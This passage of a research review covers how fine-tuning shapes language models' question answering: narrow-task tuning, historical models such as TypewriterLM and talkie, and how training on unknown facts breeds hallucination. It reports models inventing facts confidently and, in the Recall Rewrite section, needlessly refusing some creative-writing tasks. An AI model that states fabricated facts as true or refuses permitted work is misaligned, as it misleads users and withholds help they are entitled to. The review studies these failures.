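The main advantage of small experiments is that researchers can make sure the test questions were not in the training data, which is hard with a commercial model. The failure with single biographies does not seem to come from a lack of capacity, since Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with biographies of 20 million people and 1-billion-parameter models. The position effect also appears in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on real Wikipedia text.

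Zhu and colleagues' results are the best reason not to apply the 9.7% figure to models pretrained on the web. They trained Llama-2-7B on one biography per person, all from the same template, and then on questions about half of the people. The model answered 89.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, and three versions of each biography raised this only to 94.2%. Llama-2 had already read about many real people in many forms. The celebrity experiment suggests that this taught it to attach facts to names, which would explain why one version of each new biography was enough.

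The comparison isn't exact, because Zhu and colleagues used only 1,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li also cite work by Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues as confirming their results for a pretrained Llama-7B. Broad pretraining doesn't solve the problem for every kind of text, since a Llama-2 model of the same size did badly on most sentences of the film summaries, which contain more complicated facts than a template with five blanks.

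Template text is also unlike most of the web, where the same fact appears in news reports, forum posts and advertisements. To imitate this variety, *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used 200 to 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language. A later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), defends artificial biographies as a reliable way to compare model architectures, which is a more modest use than predicting how many questions a commercial model will get right.

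Famous people and events probably meet the condition for extraction without special effort, because many writers have described them. The single biography is a better model for a company manual or a new scientific paper, which may state each fact once and in a fixed place. Yang's EntiGraph results fit this, since further training on the original articles alone did not help. For such documents, a developer who relies only on later training with question-answer pairs may find that the model has memorized the text but cannot answer questions about it.

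## Does training on one narrow kind of text produce general question answering?

The experiments with invented people tested models on familiar kinds of question about people their practice questions had not covered. General question answering demands more, since a model trained only on poems, for example, would have to explain the rules of kickball or suggest a dinner menu. Hewitt and colleagues tried this with five narrow datasets. Training on four of them made base models much better at responding to general requests, though models trained on varied demonstrations still won 70% to 90% of comparisons with these narrowly trained models.

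### Five narrow tasks

The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B on each dataset, using the same chat format and loss as ordinary instruction tuning.

| Task | Examples | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 374 | A short request for a function | The code |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | A word problem from GSM8K | A worked solution that ends with "####" and the answer |
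| Poems | 571 | "Write a poem called", then a title | The poem |
| Recipes | 1,000 | "Recipe for", then a dish | A bulleted list of ingredients, then the method |
| Chess | 1,000 | The ratings of two players | The moves of a game between them |

The test was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general requests. A judge model compared each response with one from the same base model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples, with a correction for response length. The table gives average win rates over five training runs, where 50% would mean equal quality.

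| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The standard deviation between training runs was about 1 percentage point or less, so chance can't explain the gains from the first four datasets. Training on school mathematics worked best for both models. On the log-odds scale used earlier for InstructGPT, it closed 68% of the gap between the untuned model and parity with the LIMA-tuned one for Llama-2-7B, and 72% for OLMo-7B.

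The set-up somewhat favored general answering. For each dataset, Hewitt and colleagues chose among five epoch counts between 5 and 20, based on how well the tuned model handled a separate set of 56 general requests. A developer building a recipe generator would choose based on recipe quality, and might end up with a model that was worse at everything else.

A win in these comparisons also doesn't mean the answer was right. When asked how the US states got their names, one of the tuned models traced Kentucky's name to a Colonel James Kent and listed Georgia among the states named after Native American tribes. The response is well organized and stays on the subject, unlike the base model's usual output, but some of its facts are invented. Hewitt and colleagues did not score correctness separately.

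### Why chess training failed

The chess-tuned models responded to almost every request with a chess game. For example, the response to the question about the states began "1. e4 e5".

Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because chess games begin so predictably. The usual measure of predictability is entropy,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is zero if the next token is certain and high if many tokens are about equally likely. Every game in the dataset begins with the move number 1, and a few first moves account for most games. A model can predict this opening without using the prompt, so training can make "1. e4" likely after any request at all. Poems begin with many different words. Training on them can't make any one opening nearly certain, and the request still affects how the response begins.

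A predictable first token can't be the whole explanation, because every recipe response also begins with the same one, the hyphen before the first ingredient. The recipe-tuned model also used hyphens when asked about the states, but it gave a usable list, which correctly said that Delaware was named after Lord De La Warr. A hyphen can introduce a list of anything, whereas almost any text that begins "1. e4" continues as a chess game. The harm probably depends on how much the memorized opening restricts the rest of the response.

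Chess also differs from the other tasks in ways that the experiment did not separate from entropy. Its prompts are pairs of ratings, not requests in English, and its responses contain no sentences. Starting each game at move 20, where the moves vary far more, would be a simple test of the entropy explanation.

### When the training style returns

The other tuned models did not write every response as code, verse or arithmetic. To find out when a model's responses took on the style of its training data, Hewitt and colleagues gave the mathematics-tuned model the LIMA prompts. They measured how similar each prompt was to the GSM8K problems, and whether the response was closer to a GSM8K solution or to an ordinary LIMA response. They made both comparisons with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that software can compare.

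When a prompt closely resembled a school math problem, the model answered in the full GSM8K style, including its special notation for calculations. For most other prompts, the only obvious trace of GSM8K was something like "####1" at the end of an otherwise ordinary response.

The training data may explain the difference. The calculations always followed a mathematics problem, and the base model already continued mathematics problems and requests for advice very differently. Training could therefore make the notation much more likely after mathematics problems with little effect on responses to requests for advice. The closing "####" appeared in every training response, whatever the problem was about, so the model could learn to end any response with it. This is an interpretation, and the researchers did not test it inside the network.

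Hewitt and colleagues conclude that a developer who fine-tunes a base model for one task should not assume that it will do only that task. They recommend testing the model for safety as if it were a general chatbot.

### What web text already contains

A few hundred Python functions can't have taught a model how to write a biography, so the ability must come largely from pretraining. It is less clear which part of the pretraining text provides it. Hewitt and colleagues note that a request for a recipe is unlike anything in the poetry dataset but somewhat like text the base model had already processed. Cooking sites put the name of a dish before the recipe, and forums, advice columns and FAQs put a question before its answer.

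The more serious concern is that web text contains material from chatbots, such as conversations that users have posted. Even OLMo, whose developers did not deliberately add instruction data, could have been trained on such text. If a base model has already been trained on thousands of exchanges between a user and an assistant, a little training on poems might only make it reproduce the assistant's role from those exchanges.

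Descriptions of AI systems could have a similar effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. They found that discussion of AI in this data contributes to misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what developers want. They did not study whether such text helps a model answer questions. But if descriptions of AI affect how a model behaves, descriptions of a helpful assistant could make a base model more likely to respond like one.

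Pretraining a model only on text from before chatbots existed excludes both chatbot conversations and descriptions of chatbots. Several groups have built such models, mostly to study history or to test whether a model can predict events after its training text ends. Unlike web-trained models, they can help show whether ordinary human writing is enough to prepare a model for answering questions or whether that preparation comes from modern chatbot text.

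### TypewriterLM, a model from 1913

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They made about 2.6 passes through the text. Books from Harvard's libraries make up 97.7% of it. The rest includes other books, scientific papers, parliamentary debates and the proceedings of London's central criminal court. The researchers also built the tokenizer from this text so that the model's vocabulary would not be modern.

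Fine-tuning could easily have undone this work. Demonstrations written by people today, or by a current model, would have brought in modern facts and a modern idea of how an assistant talks. Luo and colleagues therefore took each response from a historical document and restricted its words. If p is the source passage, V(p) the set of words in it and A a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", the rule for a response y is

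every word of y ∈ V(p) ∪ A

Any number in the response must also appear in the passage. If a passage on beekeeping includes the sentence "The queen lays her eggs in the cells," a response could state that the queen lays eggs, but not that she reproduces, unless the passage also uses that word. A program threw out every response that broke the rule, with some allowance for different word endings and errors in the scanned text.

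The researchers made two sets of training pairs under this rule. The smaller set has 1,030 examples and follows the LIMA approach. A language model ranked candidate responses by quality, Claude Opus wrote a question or instruction for each of the best 1,000, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The other 30 examples are conversations with several turns. Half come from catechisms, which teach religious doctrine through questions and answers, and from dialogues by writers such as Lucian and Dickens. The other half come from debates in the British Parliament between 1853 and 1864, with the assistant's words copied exactly from the speeches.

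To build the larger set, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of TypewriterLM on the 1,000 single-turn examples to produce a question when given an answer. They then ran it on a large collection of historical responses and used a language model to filter out incoherent pairs, which left 287,860 question-answer pairs.

The rule keeps out modern words more reliably than modern influence. A current model wrote the questions in the smaller set and helped choose the responses, so the pairs still reflect that model's standards for a good answer. A list of permitted words also doesn't determine their order. But the responses can't contain a modern chatbot's stock phrases unless a historical author used the same words.

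### What TypewriterLM could answer

Luo and colleagues tested recall with historical events from Wikipedia's timelines. Each question briefly described an event and asked what it was and when it took place. The strict standard required the correct year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard required only a correct detail. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the answers.

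In the current version of the paper, TypewriterLM without fine-tuning met the strict standard for 0.9% of events before its cutoff. Training on the smaller set raised this to 3.6%, and training on the larger set to 6.2%. An earlier version used 563 such events. On a test of that size, the three scores would be about 5, 20 and 35 correct answers, so the improvement is probably real but is based on very few questions.

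The smaller set is clearer evidence, because 1,030 pairs on mixed subjects can hardly have taught the model many of the events in the test. With 287,860 pairs, some of the gain could come from facts in the responses. TypewriterLM's pretraining data may have included most of those facts, but training on them again as answers could still have helped, as it did for the invented people whose question-answer pairs were in the training data.

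The earlier version of the paper compares several tuned models trained on historical text. It reports a higher score for the smaller set than the current version does, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

| Tuned model | Parameters | Last year of text | Strict recall | Relaxed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 1899 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
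| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| TypewriterLM, smaller set | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 5.1% | 22.6% |
| TypewriterLM, larger set | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 25.4% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 31.1% | 51.2% |

TypewriterLM's relaxed scores are about four times its strict scores. The model often produced something correct about an event without getting the year right, but a plausible guess about a well-known war or treaty can also contain a correct detail. Luo and colleagues treat the strict and relaxed scores as lower and upper bounds.

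Its answers to questions about words are easier to assess. When asked what "train" means, the version trained on the smaller set described a body of passenger or freight cars drawn by a locomotive. It described a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses, which was a natural answer before 1913, but gave it only two wheels. For "matches", it gave a vague definition about matching things in competition and did not mention the kind that people strike. These responses read like entries from an old dictionary, and they answer the questions.

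To test general requests, Luo and colleagues used AlpacaEval prompts, removing those that needed knowledge from after 1913. In the earlier version, this left 388 of the 805 prompts. GPT-4o mini compared TypewriterLM's responses with those of GPT-1900, a smaller historical model fine-tuned on responses written freely by modern models. TypewriterLM won 43.4% of comparisons after training on the smaller set and 45.1% after the larger one. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the second result is close to a tie.

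These win rates can't be compared with those of Hewitt and colleagues, who tested their models against a much stronger opponent. They also don't show how much TypewriterLM gained from fine-tuning, because the comparison didn't include an untuned version. They do suggest that fine-tuning on answers tied to old documents can produce a chatbot nearly as good as one trained on modern answers, although TypewriterLM was twice the size of its opponent.

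The results were similar on IFEval, which tests whether responses meet requirements a program can check, such as response length. Luo and colleagues describe TypewriterLM as competitive with GPT-1900 and talkie on the prompts that remained after filtering. But those two models met only about a fifth of the individual requirements under strict scoring, so matching them is a low standard. TypewriterLM had learned to respond to requests much better than to follow them exactly.

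### How much the smaller set changed the model

Fifteen passes over the smaller set had a side effect that one pass over the larger set did not. Luo and colleagues measured how well each version predicted descriptions of historical events and their dates. They used bits per byte, which converts the loss from nats to bits and divides it by the length of the text:

bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

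A lower score means better prediction. For events before 1914, the untuned model scored 1.235, the model trained on the larger set 1.227, and the model trained on the smaller set 1.958. The last model predicted such text much worse than the untuned model, probably because it had overfit, as InstructGPT's supervised models did. It still recalled events better than the untuned model when asked about them.

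### How strong a test are the old models?

TypewriterLM is a weak model by modern standards. Its base version scored 27.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice school science questions. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about a fifth as many parameters, scored 28.2%, and random guessing would score about 25%. When TypewriterLM can't answer a question, the cause may therefore be a lack of knowledge or ability rather than the absence of chatbot text from its pretraining.

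The language of modern tests also puts TypewriterLM at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues took 2,048 questions from HellaSwag that did not depend on modern life and had Claude rewrite them in the prose of around 1800, so that a question about baking cookies might become one about baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM scored 39.0%, up from 35.9% on the original test, while the modern GPT-2 XL fell from 50.9% to 41.1%. The gap between them shrank from 15 points to 2, mostly because GPT-2 XL did worse.

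Keeping later text out of the training data was difficult. TypewriterLM once gave a correct account of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789, and a statement about the founding of Czechoslovakia to a series that began in 1882. Later volumes in each series apparently carried the date of the first. On the main test, though, no more than 0.6% of answers about events after a model's cutoff met even the relaxed standard.

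A few stray volumes of this kind matter less for question answering than for predicting the future. A congressional journal from the 1960s contains facts that the model should not have, but no conversations with a chatbot. Leaked modern web pages would be a much bigger problem, and partly for that reason the researchers removed web addresses and page code from all of the text.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) also applies the approach to Classical Chinese. It describes a model trained on premodern texts and intended for research on historical language and knowledge cutoffs.

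### talkie, a model from 1930

The largest gain in recall came from talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present in *Introducing talkie*. It was pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. According to the current version of Luo and colleagues' paper, the untuned model met the strict standard for 2.9% of past events and the tuned model for 34.5%.

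The first step of talkie's further training resembles the method used for TypewriterLM. Levine and colleagues used old books with a regular structure that software could convert into requests and responses: etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. A cookbook entry already consists of a dish's name and instructions for making it, so it needs little more than a chat format to become a demonstration. Hewitt and colleagues' recipe dataset has the same form, but talkie's data covered many more kinds of request.

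Talkie would be a good test of supervised fine-tuning on historical text if its training had stopped there, but two more steps used modern models. First, Levine and colleagues generated new prompts, such as requests for summaries or information, and had talkie respond to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses, and direct preference optimization made the preferred ones more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The last step was more supervised fine-tuning, on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

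The rise from 2.9% to 34.5% is therefore the result of all three steps. A modern judge model that can detect wrong dates can reward talkie for giving correct ones, which would bring out facts from pretraining more effectively than imitation does. Conversations with Claude could also have supplied some facts directly. Luo and colleagues tested recall only in the base model and the final one, so their results don't show how much of the rise came from the first step, which used the old reference books.

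At the start of preference training, Claude Sonnet rated talkie's responses to held-out prompts an average of 2.0 out of 5 for following instructions. By the end, the average was 3.4. These scores suggest that talkie still followed instructions rather poorly after training on the reference books, and that a large part of the improvement came later. The second score may be too high, since talkie had by then been trained to score well with the same judge.

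Levine and colleagues acknowledge the modern influence. After this stage, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles, the numbered lists typical of websites. The researchers hope eventually to use historical models as the judges. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, distinguishes the base model, trained entirely on out-of-copyright text, from the chat model, which relied on current models for its training.

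Willison also asked talkie for an SVG, a kind of computer graphic, of a pelican riding a bicycle. Talkie replied that such an SVG had been generated in 1860, described the bird's position on the saddle, and claimed that pelicans sometimes fish on horseback along the Rhine. The model could not have learned what an SVG was from text before 1931. It still answered in the form of an encyclopedia entry, which suggests that a model can produce the form of an answer without the knowledge needed to give one.

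Levine and colleagues got a cleaner result from the base model by giving it example programs in Python, a language created decades after 1930, and asking it to write new ones. It solved a few simple problems. For instance, given a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All of its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, but a model can evidently learn to continue an unfamiliar pattern of problem and solution without training on any web text.

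Levine and colleagues also trained the comparison model that a better experiment would need. This "modern twin" had the same architecture and used the same amount of computation, but was trained on web text instead of old text. Before any fine-tuning, the two models did similarly well on language understanding and arithmetic, while the twin did better on tests of knowledge. About half of the overall gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Poor scans probably explain some of the rest. In separate tests, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned about 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

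Fine-tuning both twins on the same pairs from old reference books, with no modern judge, would show how much web pretraining contributes to question answering. Fine-tuning them on the poems or the school mathematics problems would repeat Hewitt and colleagues' experiment without chatbot text in the background. Luo and colleagues and Levine and colleagues both used varied pairs, so neither project shows whether a historical model would answer general questions after training on a single task.

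### Questions and answers before the web

Text written before chatbots existed still contains many questions with answers. The catechisms that Luo and colleagues used for fine-tuning came from the same period as their pretraining text. Witnesses in criminal trials answer questions from lawyers, ministers answer questions in Parliament, and characters in novels answer one another. In TypewriterLM's pretraining text, the parliamentary debates, trial proceedings and a collection of early dialogues total about 230 million tokens, or 0.4% of the text. The library books must contain far more, in schoolbooks, fiction and religious works.

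The 230 million tokens, though only a 0.4% share, are more than 300 times the length of all the demonstrations used for InstructGPT. TypewriterLM therefore had ample opportunity to learn that an answer tends to follow a question and should be about the same subject.

The historical models therefore make it unlikely that a model must be pretrained on chatbot conversations before fine-tuning can teach it to answer questions. They can't show that fine-tuning would also work on a model pretrained on text without any questions and answers. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the dialogues, catechisms and question-based schoolbooks from the old text, pretrain a second model on the rest, and fine-tune both models on the same narrow data. Removing every question with its answer from 54 billion tokens of scanned text would be very hard, and removing all the dialogue would also remove much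 of the fiction.

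## When does fine-tuning teach a model to make up answers?

A fine-tuning example may answer a question with a fact that the model never learned in pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to state it anyway. Several researchers have argued that this teaches models to hallucinate, or make up statements and present them as fact. Experiments show that models become less accurate as they learn unknown facts in fine-tuning, but more recent work suggests that much of this drop comes from damage to facts they had already stored, rather than from learning to guess.

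### How a correct demonstration can teach guessing

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested which questions Google's base model PaLM 2-S could answer before they fine-tuned it. The model always correctly named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind. When asked where Benedict is located, it gave answers such as Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas, but never the expected Hubbard County.

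A demonstration with the answer "Ernest Holmes" trains the model to retrieve a fact it already knows, but the model doesn't know the fact behind the answer "Hubbard County". *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) describes two possible results of training on an answer the model doesn't know. The model may memorize that one question and its answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may learn something more general, which in this case can only be to name a plausible place with confidence.

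The loss also discourages the model from admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose it considers 50 places equally likely and gives "I don't know" a probability of q. If the demonstration names one of the places, the loss is

L = −log((1 − q) / 50) = log 50 − log(1 − q)

This is 4.61 nats if q is 0.5 and 3.91 if q is 0. Training therefore pushes q toward 0, even though the model can't identify the right place.

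The earliest statement of the argument that Gekhman and colleagues cite is a post on the AI Alignment Forum by Leo Gao. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, discusses behavior cloning, which means training a model to imitate expert demonstrations. If h is something the expert knows and the model doesn't, the model learns to produce a response x with probability

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

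Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing h and then writing as confidently as someone who had observed it. Gao predicted that a model would become overconfident where its demonstrators had more information than it did, and underconfident where they had less. Better models would have the same problem, because imitation does not reward accurate estimates of the model's own certainty.

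OpenAI (2022) made this argument when it introduced ChatGPT, writing that supervised training misleads a model because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows", not on what the demonstrator knows. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman also presented the argument in a talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder. He predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more because they lack facts that ChatGPT has.

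A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that InstructGPT's supervised model made up less information than GPT-3 or the version trained with reinforcement learning. That result doesn't conflict with Goldberg's argument, which is about closed-book questions, because the prompts in that test supplied the facts.

### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues used short questions made from the Wikidata database. For each question, they gave PaLM 2-S ten prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected one most-likely answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was true of 36% of the questions. They divided the rest into three groups by whether the most-likely answer was correct always, sometimes or never.

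They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. A larger share of unknown facts always meant lower accuracy, but the size of the effect depended on how long training lasted. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. It performed best after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. By 50 epochs, the model had learned everything in the dataset, and the unknown examples clearly lowered its accuracy.

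A simple equation described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the training examples are unknown to the model, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a dataset fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from the training data, though by less.

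The researchers also trained a model on one kind of fact at a time. The table shows percent accuracy on the whole test set, which includes many unknown facts, and on questions the base model had always answered correctly.

| Base model's answers to the training questions | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 epochs | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
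| Always correct | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes correct | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Correct only when sampling | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never correct | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts alone, the model got only 55.8% of the well-known facts right. The best training examples were facts the base model sometimes got right, probably because they gave it practice with answers it could not yet recall reliably.

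Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. When the training data contained equal numbers of known and unknown facts, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on other facts it had already known peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Without unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

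### Guessing or forgetting?

These results are weaker evidence for Gao's argument than they appear. The argument implies that a model will guess confidently when it lacks the answer, but the experiments mostly measured errors on questions the model used to get right. Forgetting could also cause those errors.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested guessing more directly by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the model favored the correct letter if the subject was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C. So the model had learned a default response for questions it couldn't answer,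 copied from the unfamiliar training examples. When those examples are ordinary demonstrations, the default it learns is a confident answer.

Kaplan and colleagues looked for the cause of the forgetting by teaching a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. The two kinds should have done similar harm if training on unknown facts simply teaches a habit of answering. In a test with 10,000 facts, partly realistic names did an intermediate amount of harm.

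Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names. If the model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece. This explains the forgetting well, but it doesn't rule out that the model learned to guess. The test covered only places the model knew before fine-tuning, so it couldn't show how the model handled unfamiliar ones. The model might also have learned to guess only for identifiers, which look nothing like real cities.

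### Invented people and specialist documents

Every answer in a narrow synthetic dataset can be new to the model, as when a researcher invents 500 people and fine-tunes a model on their birthplaces and employers without pretraining it on their biographies. This is the worst case in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, and realistic names may make it worse.

Pretraining a model on the biographies before fine-tuning solves the problem only if the model can then retrieve the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's model mostly could not when it was trained on only one biography per person. Fine-tuning on facts that a model has memorized but can't retrieve is probably close to fine-tuning on facts it doesn't know. A developer can check for such facts with few-shot prompts before fine-tuning.

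Zucchet and colleagues found that, even without question-answer training, their models made overconfident predictions about invented people who weren't in the training data as soon as they began to learn facts about those who were. The models were still less confident about the unseen people than about the ones in the data. Later training on new people damaged the models' stored facts within a few hundred updates, before the models had learned much about the new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final damage but did not prevent the early damage.

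Question-answer pairs made from a company manual or a medical text create a similar mismatch. The generator has the document in its prompt when it writes the answers, but the tuned model has to produce them from memory. Gekhman and colleagues cite a related result from the paper on FLAME, a method for making training data. A model tuned on responses written with access to documents was less factual than one tuned on responses written without that access.

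### Matching the answers to what the model knows

One remedy is to remove facts the model doesn't know from the demonstrations. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning in *Stick to What You Know* and compared four versions of it. They started from 3,468 English prompts and human-written responses in the Open Assistant collection, and fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model with each version.

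- **FLAME** replaces responses to factual prompts with the base model's own.
- **UNIT-cut** deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. It builds on *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025).
- **Evidence Rewrite** also starts from the base model's responses, but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports.
- **Recall Rewrite** keeps the parts of the human-written response that the base model can recall.

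In Recall Rewrite, GPT-5 mini splits a response into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini compares the answers with the claim. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get one that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

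Becker and colleagues asked each tuned model for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects from a test called WildHalu. Software split the responses into claims and checked them against sources.

| Training data | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Share of biography claims supported | Share of WildHalu claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
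| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite gave the most reliable responses but also the fewest. Judging by the figures, it cut unsupported claims in the biographies from about 9,000 to 2,000, but also halved the supported ones. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and kept almost all the supported ones, so it may be the better choice for a developer who wants informative answers.

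A combined measure, FActScore, makes Recall Rewrite look better than this. Its score on the biographies rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but FActScore counts a refusal as fully correct, and the 252 refusals account for 50.4 of the 76.4 points. The refusals were mostly sensible, however, since nearly all of them concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up.

The model was also more cautious on a test that mixes answerable questions with questions that involve invented things or false premises. On one part of the test, Recall Rewrite raised the share of unanswerable questions the model refused from 51% to 79%. The published precision figures imply that the model also refused about 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%. Its average score on four tests of general ability fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9, partly because it needlessly refused some tasks, mostly creative writing.

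The best evidence that unknown claims cause the problem comes from a further experiment, in which Becker and colleagues made three datasets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals but varied which factual claims the other responses kept. With only known claims, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% for an even mixture and 39.1% for only unknown claims. The model refused to write 214 biographies with only known claims, 13 with the mixture and 4 with only unknown claims. Examples of refusal thus had little effect when the other responses included unknown claims. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the responses with only known claims also contained more claims on average.

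Removing unknown facts doesn't help a developer who wants to teach new ones. To teach new facts while preserving known ones, Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on known facts for one epoch, kept a frozen copy, and added a penalty in later training when the model's probabilities moved away from the copy's. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. To teach only the answer format, a developer can also train just the attention layers. A model trained this way learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on known ones.

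### Teaching a model to decline

A developer can change the answer in an unknown example to "I don't know" instead of deleting the example. Gekhman and colleagues did this with a dataset in which half the facts were unknown. At the best point in training, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, which means it answered about 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly. The ordinary model answered every question and got 43% right and 57% wrong. Declining to answer therefore reduced wrong answers much more than correct ones. Accuracy on the answered questions also did not fall with longer training.

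The labels have to match the gaps in the model's knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained one model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and another on the same number of such responses assigned regardless of familiarity. The first declined more often as questions became less familiar, but the second declined at about the same rate throughout. *KARL* (2026) points out that developers must therefore test each model and make new labels for it. Labels copied from a different model would mark the wrong questions as unknown. Goldberg notes that a model trained on ChatGPT's answers might also learn to decline questions it could have answered.

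### Rewards for declining

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to decline without a list of what it knows, because it scores the model's own answers. Whether it does so depends on the scoring. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If declining scores 0 and the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile only if

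2p − 3(1 − p) > 0

or p > 0.6. With this reward, the model increasingly declined as questions became less familiar. When declining also scored −3, it guessed instead. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that much current training makes this mistake by scoring "I don't know" the same as an error.

A reward can't reinforce a response that the model never produces, so Goldberg suggests starting with some supervised examples of declining to answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on such examples, followed by reinforcement learning.

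Long answers are harder to score because they mix true and false claims, and a reward model can misjudge claims about unfamiliar subjects. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on responses from the same base model. The claims in these responses about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so the reward model learned to give low scores on those subjects. On average, 64% of the claims in biographies written by a model trained with this reward model were true, compared with 53% with an ordinary reward model and 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

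The developers of OLMo 3 7B released the model after each training stage, which let Becker and colleagues compare the stages. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. Refusals rose from 9 to 229 out of 500. Recall Rewrite, applied to the same base model with no later stages, reached 47.3% with 120 refusals. On WildHalu, it scored 82.7%, compared with 78.5% for the fully trained OLMo model. Becker and colleagues did not test whether combining Recall Rewrite with reinforcement learning would work better than either alone.

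## What else does a model pick up from narrow training data?

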